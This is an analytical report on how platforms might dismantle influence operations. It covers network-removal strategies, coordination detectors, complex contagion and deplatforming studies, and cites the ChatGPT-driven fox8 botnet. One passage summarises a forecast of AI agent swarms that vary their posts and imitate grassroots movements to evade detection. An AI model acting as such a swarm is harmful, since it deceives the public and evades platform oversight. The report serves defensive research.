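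The average bot was followed by 13.7 other bots, or 1.2% of the botnet, with a standard deviation of 5.2. Such an even spread is very unusual. On Bluesky, the standard deviation of follower counts was about 15 times the mean. Yang and Menczer take the evenness as a sign that the operator engineered the follow links.

The bots had an average of 74 followers of all kinds, with a standard deviation of 36.7. Whatever the exact distribution, these figures imply that the 114 most followed bots, 10% of the botnet, had at most 25% of its followers. Deleting them would therefore have removed at most that share of the follower links, compared with 10% for 114 bots chosen at random. On Twitter as a whole in 2012, the most followed 10% of accounts had at least 70% of the followers.

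Breaking up the botnet's internal follow network would have been harder still. If the follower counts formed a bell curve and the links were otherwise random, the condition for one-way networks implies that Twitter would have had to find and delete roughly 80% of the bots, or some 900 of the 1,140 accounts, even if it started with the most followed. If it deleted them in random order, it would have had to remove about 93%.

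The bots did not divide into originators and amplifiers either. On average, 26% of a bot's tweets were original, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes. Yang and Menczer suspect that the same set of probabilities determined what every account did, and that ChatGPT supplied only the text.

The closest thing to a hub was outside the botnet. The three websites shared an IP address, and one site's Twitter account got many of its replies, retweets and likes from the bots. Twitter could have deleted that account and blocked links to the sites, but only about 3% of the bots' tweets linked to them, so most of the activity would have continued.

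Yang and Menczer found fox8 only because its operator was careless. Some of the bots had posted ChatGPT refusals containing the phrase "as an AI language model", and the researchers searched for it. A single network caught this way cannot show whether more careful operators build networks with more hubs or fewer.

### Operations in separate pieces

An operation can also consist of several groups with no links between them. Deleting the best-connected account in one group then does not affect the others. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, from October 2026, looks for such groups in 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. The researchers linked accounts that had posted through the same third-party apps. Two of the groups belonged to the IRA and had 139 and 58 accounts. Both spread the same false stories, including one about an invented incident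 at a chemical company, but used different versions of a custom posting tool.

The researchers point out that the two groups had no accounts in common and suggest that the IRA split its operation deliberately to make detection harder. The lack of overlap is weak evidence for this. The researchers linked two accounts only if their app use was identical, and each account in any network belongs to just one connected group, so the two groups could not have overlapped whatever the IRA intended. The separate tools might reflect separate teams, or the IRA might have set up new accounts whenever it updated its software.

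The 11 groups in the Israel-Hamas data were also separate, and Elmas and colleagues concluded that there was "no single hub whose removal would neutralize the whole". Groups of six to 11 accounts were fully or almost fully linked, while those with 16 or more were more sparsely linked.

However, these links represent similar behaviour, not reposts between members. As in the six-account example, a coordination network links accounts that amplify the same originator to each other but not to the originator. A cluster that seems to have no hub may therefore be the outer accounts of a star-shaped repost network, with the originator at its centre.

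Most of the 11 groups concentrated their reposts on a few accounts, often those of identifiable organisations or commentators. One group of eight accounts reposted almost nothing except an Indian fact-checking organisation and supplied 29% of the reposts that organisation received in the data. Another group focused on an Indonesian news account but supplied only 6% of its reposts. Deleting the amplifiers would have removed a much larger share of reposts from the first account than from the second. Deleting the reposted account would have ended the star-shaped pattern in both cases, but the platform would first have to show that the account belonged to the operation. If it did not, the platform would be removing a real hub and would face all the objections to doing so.

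### How accounts without hubs do harm

A network of minor accounts may not be worth much effort if few people see its posts. How much damage it can do is the subject of SimSoM, a model of a social media platform from Indiana University. In Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, the model runs on the follow links among about 10,000 real Twitter accounts, to which the researchers added fake ones. It works as follows:

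1. At each step, an account either posts a new message or reshares one from its feed, which contains recent messages from the accounts it follows.
2. If it reshares, the chance of picking a given message is proportional to the message's appeal, multiplied by the number of times followed accounts have shared it and by a factor that shrinks as the message ages.
3. The message then enters the feeds of the account's followers.

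Messages from ordinary accounts vary in quality, while those from fake accounts always have zero quality. The outcome is the average quality of the messages in ordinary users' feeds, as a share of what it would be without fake accounts.

The most important factor in the model is infiltration, the probability that an ordinary user follows a given fake account. At an infiltration of 10%, average quality fell to less than half. Other tactics did less damage. With infiltration at 1%, quality stayed near 70% even when every fake message had the maximum appeal, or when the researchers boosted the engagement of fake messages 64-fold. In this model, fake accounts do harm mainly by attracting many ordinary followers, and none of them needs to be a hub.

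An infiltration of 10% is high, though. In a December 2023 preprint of the same work, Truong and colleagues used about 500 fake accounts for 10,000 ordinary ones, or 5%. At 10% infiltration, the average user follows 50 fake accounts, and each fake account has about 1,000 ordinary followers. The fox8 bots each had about 60 followers outside the botnet, on a platform with hundreds of millions of accounts. The most dramatic result therefore applies to an operation that has overrun one community rather than to a typical botnet.

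The preprint also notes that adding fake accounts has the same effect on quality as raising infiltration, so deleting a share of the fake accounts should lower infiltration by that share. To reduce the damage from its level at 10% infiltration to its level at 1%, a platform would have to delete 90% of the fake accounts. The order of deletion would make little difference, because ordinary users in the model follow fake accounts at random. The fake accounts have some hubs among themselves, so deleting those first might help slightly, but the researchers did not test deletions.

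The 2024 version tested whether an operation gains by seeking out real hubs. Fake accounts did less harm when popular users were more likely to follow them than when they had the same number of followers selected at random. The low-quality messages piled up in popular users' feeds, where they competed with one another for reshares, and many other feeds stayed relatively clean.

The original version of the model produced more mixed results. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) found that targeting popular users was slightly more harmful than random targeting at low infiltration, and less harmful only when infiltration exceeded about 1%. That model was simpler. It used artificial networks, and earlier shares did not affect what people reshared. The later work does not quite overturn this result, because the 2023 preprint found significant differences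 only at high infiltration and reported its targeting results for 10% infiltration, so a small operation might still gain a little from a popular follower.

SimSoM provides ambiguous evidence on whether to remove real hubs. Feeds deteriorated more in a network with hubs than in a version of the same network with the links spread evenly, but the researchers kept every user and only rearranged the links. A platform that deletes popular accounts also loses what they post, including good information. SimSoM also leaves out recommendations and search, so its fake accounts can reach people only through follow links. This makes followers look more important than they are for an operation that relies on replies.

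### Removing the whole cluster

If no account stands out, a platform can treat the group as the unit and delete all of it. To find the group, it can build a coordination network, following the general recipe from the first section. Elmas and colleagues filled in the details as follows:

1. For each account, they listed the accounts it had reposted and the hashtags, links, words and images it had used. They ignored items that fewer than five accounts had used, and accounts with fewer than five items of a given type.
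2. They scored how similar each pair of accounts was on each type of item, giving more weight to rare items.
3. They kept only the top 0.001% of pairs.
4. They combined the remaining links into one network and picked out every connected group of at least six accounts.
5. They examined each group's posts to find out what it was promoting.

The score in step 2 is the cosine similarity, which compares the proportions in which two accounts use the same items. Suppose account P reposts X three times and Y four times, while account Q reposts X four times and Y three times. Multiplying their counts for each item and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The next step is to divide by the length of each list of counts, which is the square root of 3² + 4², or 5, for both accounts. The score is 24/25, or 0.96. An account that reposts X three times and Z four times has only X in common with P,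 so their score is 9/25, or 0.36. (The example leaves out the extra weight for rare items.)

The cutoff in step 3 largely determines what the platform finds. Elmas and colleagues set theirs so high that shared hashtags, links and images produced no groups, leaving only shared reposts and similar wording. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* describes a less arbitrary way to choose. With a low cutoff, nearly all accounts belong to one large component. Raising the cutoff removes weak links until the component breaks into small, tight groups, and the researchers set the cutoff just beyond that point. This is the same kind of break-up as in premise 1, except that the researchers delete links to find the groups rather than accounts to stop them.

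Deleting the whole group is clearly more effective against a cluster than removing hubs. In the example, deleting only three of the ten accounts leaves the other seven working together. The platform also doesn't need to know who follows whom, and it can find amplifiers that have no audience. But the platform must identify the group correctly, because a mistake affects every account in it.

### How often detection fails

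Checking accounts one at a time would not have exposed fox8. Botometer, the bot detector used in the 2016 studies, rated nearly all of its accounts as human. Yang and Menczer also tried two tools for recognising AI-written text. One gave nearly every post a score close to zero. The other looked promising on their test data but then labelled 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts as bots. The researchers manually checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts, and only a few looked suspicious. These tools date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current detectors. Yang and Menczer argue that the bots' shared websites, similar hashtags and interactions with one another could have revealed them, but they did not run a coordination detector to test this.

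Such detectors have had modest results when researchers have run them on known operations. The October 2026 study used data on 26 operations, each with ordinary accounts for comparison. For every account, the researchers counted the types of behaviour on which it matched some other account more closely than chance would explain. They calculated how often a randomly chosen operation account would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The median across the operations was 0.56, rising to 0.64 with data on which apps the accounts had used. X no longer gives outsiders that data, but presumably has it.

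A score of 0.64 is far too low for automatic deletion. Even a much better detector would make many mistakes, because most accounts are real. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are fake. A detector that catches 80% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the real ones would flag 800 fake accounts and 999 real ones. Flagging only accounts that form a tight group should reduce the number of real ones, but real people who act together would still be flagged.

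### Activists and AI swarms

Genuine activists often do what coordination detectors look for. They repost the same leaders, use the same hashtags and paste the text that a campaign gives them. Elmas and colleagues considered at least four of their 11 groups consistent with open organising. One reposted a Muslim community's press office and publications, and another asked for satellite internet for Gaza. Only three groups had widely reposted any of the 12 misleading posts.

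The tone of the posts did not indicate which groups had spread misleading ones. The group that boosted the fact-checking organisation had spread five misleading posts, but used less toxic language than ordinary users. The group with the most toxic language had spread none. A platform that deleted the most toxic groups first would have made the wrong choice in both cases.

Reading the posts may not settle the matter either, because a platform enforcing an authenticity policy needs to know who runs the accounts, not whether their claims are true. The Quaker group's ceasefire appeal, for example, was real, and the organisation promoted it openly. But the accounts that copied it had posted almost no other original tweets and reposted heavily, so Elmas and colleagues suspected, but could not confirm, that someone had used a network of bots to spread it.

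AI could make such cases harder to tell apart. In a January 2026 paper in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm by five features. Its agents have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. Fox8 falls well short of this definition, while the agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation come closer.

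Agents that vary what they write and when they post would be harder for coordination detectors to spot. Schroeder and colleagues also expect attackers to imitate the patterns of real grassroots movements. They suggest that swarms could work from the edges of a social network instead of seeking central positions, which would make them harder to find by ranking accounts by degree. They present much of this as a forecast.

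The simulation gives some reason to doubt that varied text will be enough to avoid detection. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between posts by different operators averaged 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for ordinary agents. The operators' choices of what to repost were also about three times as similar as those of ordinary agents. Ballon reports that the researchers therefore advise platforms to focus less on individual posts and more on how accounts behave together. But the operators were all promoting the same candidate, which would make their posts alike anyway, and nobody had asked them to avoid detection. Agents that try to look independent would presumably be less alike, but they would also have to give up some of the mutual reposting that makes a cluster useful.

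A platform that is unsure about a cluster doesn't have to delete it. Schroeder and colleagues propose giving synthetic engagement less weight when ranking posts. In the ten-account example, ignoring reposts within the group would cancel all 90 of them without the platform having to decide which accounts are fake. If the group turned out to be real activists, they would lose some visibility but keep their accounts and followers. This approach wouldn't affect posts that followers see directly, so it would work best against clusters whose accounts exist mainly to inflate one another's numbers.

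## Communities and the accounts that connect them

A cluster of fake accounts can keep working after losing any one member, and so may the larger communities of real users that an operation tries to reach. Under Premise 5, neither kind of group gives the messages another route once the hubs are gone. If that is false, a platform could try removing bridge accounts, which link communities, instead of hubs. Most bridge accounts, like most hubs, belong to real people, but an operation's own account can also be a bridge if it has followers in two communities that otherwise have little contact.

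### Two communities and one bridge

Suppose a network has two communities of 21 accounts each. Each community has a hub linked to the other 20 members. Those 20 are arranged in a circle, and each is also linked to the two nearest accounts on each side. One more account, the bridge, is linked to one non-hub member of each community. The network has 43 accounts and 122 links in total.

Modularity, or *Q*, measures how clearly a network divides into communities. It is the share of links that fall inside communities, minus the share that would fall there if the links were random but every account kept its degree:

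*Q* = Σ (*e* − *a*²).

The sum runs over all communities. For each one, *e* is the share of the network's links inside it, and *a* is the share of all link ends that belong to its members. If we count the bridge as part of one community, 99% of the links are inside a community, compared with 50% expected by chance, so *Q* is 0.49. The maximum *Q* is 0.5 with two communities and approaches 1 with many.

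An account's betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other accounts that run through it.

| Account | Number | Links | Betweenness | Largest connected group after deleting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 2 | 20 | 47% | 42 |
| Bridge | 1 | 2 | 51% | 21 |
| Bridge's contact | 2 | 6 | 51% | 22 |
| Other member | 38 | 5 | 2% or less | 42 |

Deleting one or both hubs leaves all the other accounts connected, but deleting the bridge separates the communities, even though the bridge ranks last by degree, the number of links an account has.

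Separating communities helps only if the message has not yet spread between them. If the operation already has an account in each community, its messages can reach every member without a bridge account, so deleting that account does not stop them. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to map social networks, identify vulnerable communities and enter them with messages tailored to each. If a model can easily maintain many personas, an operation has little reason to start in one community and wait for a bridge account to carry its posts to the next.

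### Immunising bridges

Epidemiologists have compared bridges with hubs as targets for vaccination. Salathé and Jones (2010), in *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, simulated outbreaks among 2,000 people in 50 communities of 40. They started with a *Q* of about 0.76 and raised it by turning links between communities into links within them. Before each outbreak, they made selected people immune. People who recovered could not catch the disease again, unlike in Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's model.

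As *Q* rose, degree predicted betweenness less well. When only a few people could be immunized, choosing them by betweenness led to smaller outbreaks than choosing them by degree. A related measure did best overall. It counts how often random walks between other people pass through a given person, so it also includes longer routes.

The simulated networks put the degree ranking at a disadvantage because everyone had a similar number of contacts and there were no real hubs. Salathé and Jones therefore also used Facebook friendships at five US universities, with 620 to 13,081 people and a *Q* between 0.66 and 0.91. The random-walk measure again beat degree, especially when few people were immune. But to approximate physical contact, the researchers kept only friendships between people who shared a dormitory, or a subject and class year. Posts can also spread through the excluded friendships,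 so bridges may matter less online.

Targeting bridges also loses its advantage when communities are very sharply separated. At the highest values of *Q*, a method Salathé and Jones designed to find bridges did slightly worse than immunising random contacts of random people. Outbreaks rarely left the community where they began, so immunising its bridges did little to contain them. An operation that plants accounts directly in its target community creates much the same situation, because its messages don't need to cross a bridge to get there.

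### Breaking a network along its communities

Requião da Cunha, González-Avella and Gonçalves (2015), in *Fast Fragmentation of Networks Using Module-Based Attacks*, used bridges to break up networks as quickly as possible. Their module-based attack works as follows:

1. Divide the network into communities with a standard algorithm.
2. List the nodes that have links to other communities.
3. Rank them by betweenness.
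4. Delete them in that order, skipping any that no longer link two communities or that have already broken away from the largest component.

In the power grid of the western United States, deleting 142 of 4,941 nodes split the network into fragments of at most 210 nodes. Deleting the same number chosen by degree or betweenness alone left more than 4,000 nodes connected.

The researchers also tested three social networks. They scored the attack's advantage over an ordinary betweenness ranking by multiplying two ratios. The first is how many times smaller the largest fragment was after the same number of deletions, and the second is how many times more deletions the ordinary ranking needed to do the same damage. The score was 38 for Twitter and 23 for Google+. A score of 38 could mean that the attack left a fragment about six times smaller and needed about a sixth as many deletions.

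On Facebook the score was only 4, despite a *Q* of 0.81, because the hubs were also the bridges. Deleting three accounts cut the largest component to a quarter of the network, whichever ranking the researchers used. A platform would have to check its own data to find out whether its most connected accounts are also its bridges.

None of the three datasets resembles a whole platform. The Facebook data had about two links per user, compared with about 190 on the whole platform in 2011, so most friendships must be missing. The Twitter and Google+ data had about three links per account. Networks this sparse are full of dead ends, which makes them easy to break up by any method.

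Requião da Cunha and colleagues also ranked the nodes only once, at the start, and expected a smaller advantage if both methods updated their rankings after each deletion. *A comparative analysis of approaches to network-dismantling* (Wandelt, Sun and colleagues, 2018) supports that expectation. On its artificial networks, a community-based attack never significantly beat the best betweenness method, whatever the modularity.

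Community-based removal still has practical advantages. In *Exploring the landscape of dismantling strategies based on the community structure*, Musciotto and Miccichè (2023) repeatedly deleted the node with the most links outside its own community, identifying the communities again after each deletion. In networks with clear communities, this method did much better than an updated degree ranking and came close to updated betweenness, while running five or six times faster than betweenness. The advantage shrank as the communities became less distinct. Because community detection is partly random, each run produced a different list of deletions, but the lists worked about equally well. A platform could therefore choose the list with the fewest real people on it.

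### Collective influence

No known algorithm can efficiently find the smallest set of accounts whose removal breaks up a large network, so practical methods approximate it. One of the best known comes from Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*. It scores an account by its own degree and by the degrees of the accounts a fixed number of steps away:

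collective influence = (*k* − 1) × Σ (*k*ⱼ − 1),

where *k* is the account's degree and the sum covers every account *j* at exactly the chosen distance. As in the derivation of the giant component, each degree loses one for the link by which a message arrives. To run the method, a platform would:

1. choose a distance, such as two steps;
2. calculate the score for every account;
3. delete the account with the highest score;
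4. update the degrees and scores, then repeat until the giant component is gone.

In the 43-account example, the bridge's two contacts have six links each. Each contact is two steps away from the other contact and from 15 members of its own community, who have five links each. Each contact therefore scores 5 × (15 × 4 + 5) = 325. Ordinary members score 244 and the bridge scores 70. The hubs score only 19, because almost every account they can reach is one step away. The method therefore removes one of the bridge's contacts first, which immediately separates the communities.

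In a network of Twitter users, removing accounts in order of collective influence eliminated the giant component. Removing the same number by degree or several other measures left 30–70% of the network connected. Morone and Makse explain that many hubs were linked to one another, so removing several of them partly duplicated the damage.

The theory behind collective influence assumes that a network has few short loops, but communities have many, because two friends of the same person are often friends too. That may be why collective influence performed about the same as degree in Musciotto and Miccichè's tests.

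*NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 methods on 185 real networks, the largest with 1.69 million nodes. It measured how many nodes each method had to delete before the largest component held no more than 10% of the network.

| Method | Median share of nodes deleted | Networks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 100% |
| Degree, ranked once | 20.0% | 100% |
| Degree, updated | 16.1% | 100% |
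| Collective influence | 13.7% | 95% |
| CoreHD | 10.7% | 100% |
| Betweenness, updated | 10.3% | 67% |

Each median covers only the networks on which the method finished. Updated betweenness did not finish on any network with more than 100,000 nodes, so its figure is not fully comparable, and the method is impractical for a platform. CoreHD is a variant of the degree ranking that repeatedly strips out dead ends, then deletes the most connected node among those left. Better methods can cut deletions by about a third compared with updated degree, but 10.7% of a platform with 500 million accounts would still be 53.5 million accounts.

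### Charging for each removal

All these rankings treat every deletion as equally costly, whether the account belongs to a commentator with a million followers or to a bot with none. Ren, Gleinig and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Network Dismantling*, gave each node its own cost and looked for the cheapest way to break up the network:

1. Assign a cost to every node. The researchers mostly used its number of links.
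2. Weight each link by the combined cost of the two nodes it joins.
3. Split the network into two parts so that the links between them have a low total weight.
4. Find a cheap set of nodes that touches all those links, and delete it.
5. Repeat within each part until every component is small enough.

In the 43-account example, deleting a hub would cost 20 and deleting the bridge would cost 2.

Removing hubs can work less well than removing users at random when methods are compared by the share of links they destroy instead of the number of users they delete. On a small social network for hamster owners, a leading method that ignores link losses shrank the largest component to 80% of its size by deleting just 5% of the users. But those users were so well connected that deleting them destroyed 40% of all links. Random deletions that destroyed the same share of links shrank the component slightly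 further, to about 75%, and the method that takes link losses into account shrank it to 62%.

It also did better on Pokec, a social network with 1.63 million users. Halving the largest component would still have destroyed 69% of the links between users, compared with 91% for the method that ignored how many links were lost.

A platform could set the removal cost close to zero for accounts it has identified as fake and very high for real ones. The method would then select fake accounts that help hold the network together, and real accounts only as a last resort. However, fake accounts with few followers rarely hold anything together, so deleting them might achieve little. Ren and colleagues also warn that using their method against misinformation could lead to censorship if a government or company decides what counts as misinformation.

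### What a platform would need to know

Follower counts are enough to rank accounts by degree, but all of these alternatives need more data. Collective influence at two steps requires a list of who is linked to whom, and betweenness requires every shortest path in the network. Community-based methods need an up-to-date division into communities. The cost-aware version also needs an estimate of how likely each account is to be fake and how much its removal would hurt real users.

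A platform would also have to adapt the methods to one-way links. *Optimal dismantling of directed networks* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate measure for networks with such links, designed to shrink the component in which all nodes can reach one another.

A more serious gap in Twitter's repost data is that it records only the original author, so it can't be used to tell which account introduced a post to a new community. To find the accounts that carry an operation's messages between communities, a platform would need its own logs of whose repost each user saw.

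No recent work directly tests removing an operation's bridge accounts. The takedown simulation by Elmas and colleagues deleted coordinated accounts, but ranked them by their reposts, not by their position between communities. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026) placed harmful content either on bridge accounts or on others in an artificial network. The choice made almost no difference to how far the influence spread, even when the bridges carried much more traffic between communities. However, the model did not simulate posts passing from account to account, and the paper concludes that showing bridges matter more would require a model that does.

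In *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation*, a false claim stayed partly confined within communities until algorithmic amplification spread it between them. Deleting bridge accounts would not stop this spread, because the recommendation feed itself connects the communities.

### When one contact is not enough

Most of the models so far assume simple contagion, in which one contact can be enough. In a complex contagion, people adopt an idea only after hearing it from two or more different contacts. Centola and Macy (2007) stress in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* that the number of sources matters, not the number of exposures, so ten posts by one friend count as one source.

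They suggest several reasons people might wait for a second source. For example, a surprising claim is more credible when different people repeat it, and joining a protest is less risky when others have already joined.

In the 43-account example, suppose that everyone needs to hear a claim from two contacts before sharing it, and that two neighbouring members of one circle start sharing a claim. The next member along has links to both and joins in, as does the member after that, until the whole community is sharing it. Deleting the hub beforehand doesn't stop this, because the members' links to one another overlap. But the claim cannot cross to the other community, because the bridge hears it from only one contact. Deleting the bridge would therefore make no difference.

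If the members were linked only to their hub, the claim could never spread this way, because none of them would have a second source. Dense communities therefore matter more than hubs for complex contagions. Such a claim also needs a wide bridge, meaning several links, to pass from one community to another. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) argues that standard centrality measures, developed for simple contagions, tend to be poor guides to how complex ones spread.

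An influence operation can make a claim seem independently confirmed by spreading it through two or more fake accounts that the same people follow. Once enough real members of a community repeat the claim, they can confirm it for one another, and it is too late to stop it from spreading by deleting the fake accounts. Before that point, a platform would need to delete enough fake accounts that no user still follows two of them, and the most important account to delete may not be the best-connected one.

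### Do posts spread this way?

Several studies have found complex contagion online. *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) used coordinated bots to spread messages on Twitter. Because the researchers controlled the bots, they could better distinguish between the effect of hearing from several sources and other explanations, such as similar people following one another. A complex contagion model explained the results better than a simple one. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* (Sprague and House, 2017) found the same for online fads, and its model predicted when the Ice Bucket Challenge would peak and how long it would last.

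Other results suggest that visibility explains part of the pattern, since users are more likely to notice a post when more of their friends share it. *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion* (Hodas and Lerman, 2014) accounted for where posts appeared on the page on Twitter and on Digg, a site where users vote on news stories. After this adjustment, the chance of sharing simply rose with each exposure. But telling users how many friends had already shared something raised it further, so fake engagement could still work.

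Clustering can also keep posts from spreading. *Impact of Repeated Exposures on Information Spreading in Social Networks* cites research on Digg in which clustering, together with the weak effect of repeated exposure, limited how far stories spread. Small changes to the theory's assumptions can also change its predictions. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) argues that long-distance links speed up even complex contagions if people sometimes adopt an idea with fewer sources than they normally need. In that case, a single bridge account would matter again.

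New data from the Russian platform VKontakte complicate the case for dense communities. Kozitsin and Proskurnikov (2026), in *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media*, studied about 290,000 users and more than 19,000 likes on 308 local news posts. Users were more likely to like a post if the friends who had already liked it belonged to separate circles. Five friends who all know one another count as one circle, while two friends count as two circles if they are not connected, either directly or through others who liked the post. After the researchers controlled for the number of circles and for likes by friends of friends, users with more friends who had liked a post were less likely to like it themselves.

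Based on these figures, an operation might gain more from two fake accounts in unrelated circles than from ten that all follow one another. But the data show only associations, and the researchers could not see what appeared in users' feeds.

The type of content probably also matters. Kozitsin and Proskurnikov cite research finding that political hashtags needed several sources to spread, while more ordinary content often spread after a single exposure. Influence operations are mostly political, so complex contagion may well describe how users come to repeat their claims, although users need only one source to see them.

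### One receptive community in 2016

The Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign shows that an operation may depend little on crossing between communities. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked a survey of 1,496 US users to the posts that could have appeared in their timelines during the eight months before the 2016 election. The top 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts, and the top 10% accounted for 98%. For posts by national news media, the top 1% accounted for only 24% of exposures. The 70% figure is imprecise because it is based on about 15 people, but the 98% figure is based on about 150.

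Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans also had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents. The most exposed users therefore probably favoured Donald Trump already, which may partly explain why the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions. The researchers measured party loyalty, not network communities, but the two probably overlap because people often follow others who share their politics.

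Removing the accounts that linked the most exposed 10% of respondents to everyone else could have prevented at most 2% of exposures, because the other 90% received only that share. It is also unclear whether deleting a few real hubs would have helped inside the group, since most exposure came through retweets by ordinary accounts that respondents followed. The share from these retweets reached 75–80% by election day.

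The operation's own accounts were a much better target. Eady and colleagues found that 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian content in respondents' timelines. If Twitter had identified and deleted those accounts before the campaign, and the operators had not replaced them, most of the exposure would have disappeared, even if the audience was tightly connected.

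## What happened when platforms removed prominent accounts

Most of the removal simulations delete existing posts and assume everyone else behaves as before. After a real ban, followers can find a substitute, follow the banned person to another site, post more in protest or lose interest. Premise 3, that removing hubs reduces what users see, holds only if these reactions don't make up for the lost posts. Platforms have banned many prominent accounts since 2016, and researchers have measured what followed. Nearly all the accounts belonged to real people, so the results apply mainly to removing real hubs and much less to removing an operation's own accounts.

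### Twitter after the attack on the Capitol

Twitter suspended Donald Trump on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol. Around the same time, it removed about 70,000 other accounts, including those of prominent conservative activists and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory.

In a 2024 *Nature* study, McCabe and colleagues evaluated the removals using data on more than 500,000 Twitter users active around the 2020 election. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that the study found a sharp drop in the share of posts linking to misinformation immediately after the removals. Part of the drop came directly from removing the accounts, because Twitter had targeted the worst offenders. But followers of the removed accounts also reshared less misinformation, and other habitual spreaders, including QAnon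 followers, chose to leave Twitter.

In 2016, people shared less misinformation immediately after Trump's victory, whereas in 2020 the rate stayed relatively high until 6 January, so an ordinary post-election lull seems unlikely to explain the sudden drop. The attack itself is a more serious rival explanation, since the violence may have discouraged some people from repeating claims of a stolen election. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reliably estimate the size of the effect amid so many other events.

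*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) compares Twitter users with Reddit users, who saw the same news but no mass removal, to separate the effects of the bans from those of the news. The study matched 762 Twitter users, recruited through a survey, to Reddit accounts that had shared news with a similar political slant during 2020. It then tracked how far each group's news sources were from the political centre.

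Immediately after the removals, the Twitter users' sources became more extreme, while the Reddit users' sources became less so. The rise on Twitter reversed within a few weeks, and the users then kept moving towards the centre, which did not happen on Reddit. The users' posts showed little sign of migration to fringe platforms. Sixteen accounts had linked to Gab, BitChute or Parler before the removals and 23 did so afterwards, but people can join Gab without linking to it on Twitter.

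Buntain and Snegovaya do not present these changes as explicitly causal. They analysed only accounts that were still active in April 2022, and conservatives were more likely to have stopped posting or left. The move towards the centre therefore describes the people who stayed. The result concerns misinformation only indirectly, because a politically moderate news source can still publish false stories.

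*Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* challenges the favourable finding in *Nature*. It compares clusters of vaccine-sceptical accounts with their own earlier trends and with similar pro-vaccine clusters. The January removals reduced activity among the targeted accounts, but their posts, and those of other accounts with similar politics, went more viral and contained worse information. Both findings could be correct, because McCabe and colleagues measured misinformation across Twitter, while the vaccine study looked at one subject within the groups most committed to it. If so, the bans reduced total misinformation but left a smaller group that spread it more effectively.

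### Hate groups on Facebook

The January removals are hard to evaluate because the Capitol attack caused the bans and changed what people wanted to talk about. Facebook's removals of hate-group leaders avoid much of this problem. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) examines six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. The timing of each removal depended on when investigators had collected enough evidence, rather than on what the group or its audience was doing.

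Thomas and Wahedi followed 26,359 people who had recently seen or engaged with the removed members' posts. They compared each audience after a removal with the audiences of groups that Facebook had not yet removed. On average, people saw nearly 0.5 fewer hateful posts per day, about 10% below the usual 4.9. The drop remained when the researchers excluded the removed members' own posts. This is better evidence for premise 3 than any simulation offers, because it shows that the audience did not simply replace those posts with similar material from other people.

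Unlike the rest, the most loyal quarter of the audience at first saw and posted more hateful content and engaged more with one another. Within two months, they too were below their previous level. A platform that checked only the first few weeks, or only the most devoted followers, might have concluded that the removals had backfired.

Both researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, and outsiders cannot check the individual data. Six removals is a small sample for this kind of comparison, and the longest observation period was 73 days. Thomas and Wahedi could not see whether people found the groups on other platforms, but they argue that the most loyal followers would have cut their Facebook activity at once if they had easily found the groups elsewhere.

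Facebook removed all the leaders it could identify so that nobody would remain to help returning members find one another. It did not remove them in order of how connected they were. Thomas and Wahedi did not compare this approach with removing a few key figures over time, so the result supports removing a whole leadership but doesn't show that the best-connected members mattered most.

### Attention to banned influencers

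Studies of individual celebrities come closer to testing the removal of hubs. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021) examined three people Twitter had banned, including Alex Jones, whose account was the most reposted in the 2016 misinformation network. The study analyzed 49 million tweets and found that conversation about all three fell significantly after the bans. But three cases on a single platform cannot show whether the conversation moved elsewhere.

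*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers by YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. It measured attention outside those platforms by tracking how often people searched for each influencer on Google or read about them on Wikipedia. It compared banned influencers with others whom platforms had not yet banned but later did.

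Attention jumped in the month of the ban, then declined. After a year, it was 63% lower on Google (margin of error 46% to 75%) and 43% lower on Wikipedia (24% to 57%) than it would otherwise have been.

Bans also had a larger effect on more prominent influencers. For the third who had received the most attention a year before the ban, bans reduced attention by a further 59% on Google and 34% on Wikipedia, compared with the rest. If a ban left a minor influencer with 60% of their expected Google searches, it would leave a prominent one with about 25%. The paper's introduction describes the effect on the prominent group as lower, but its results show a larger one. Bans for misinformation or manipulation also had larger effects than other bans, though there were only 23 such bans. These results favour removing the most prominent accounts first, at least if the aim is to reduce attention to the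 people themselves.

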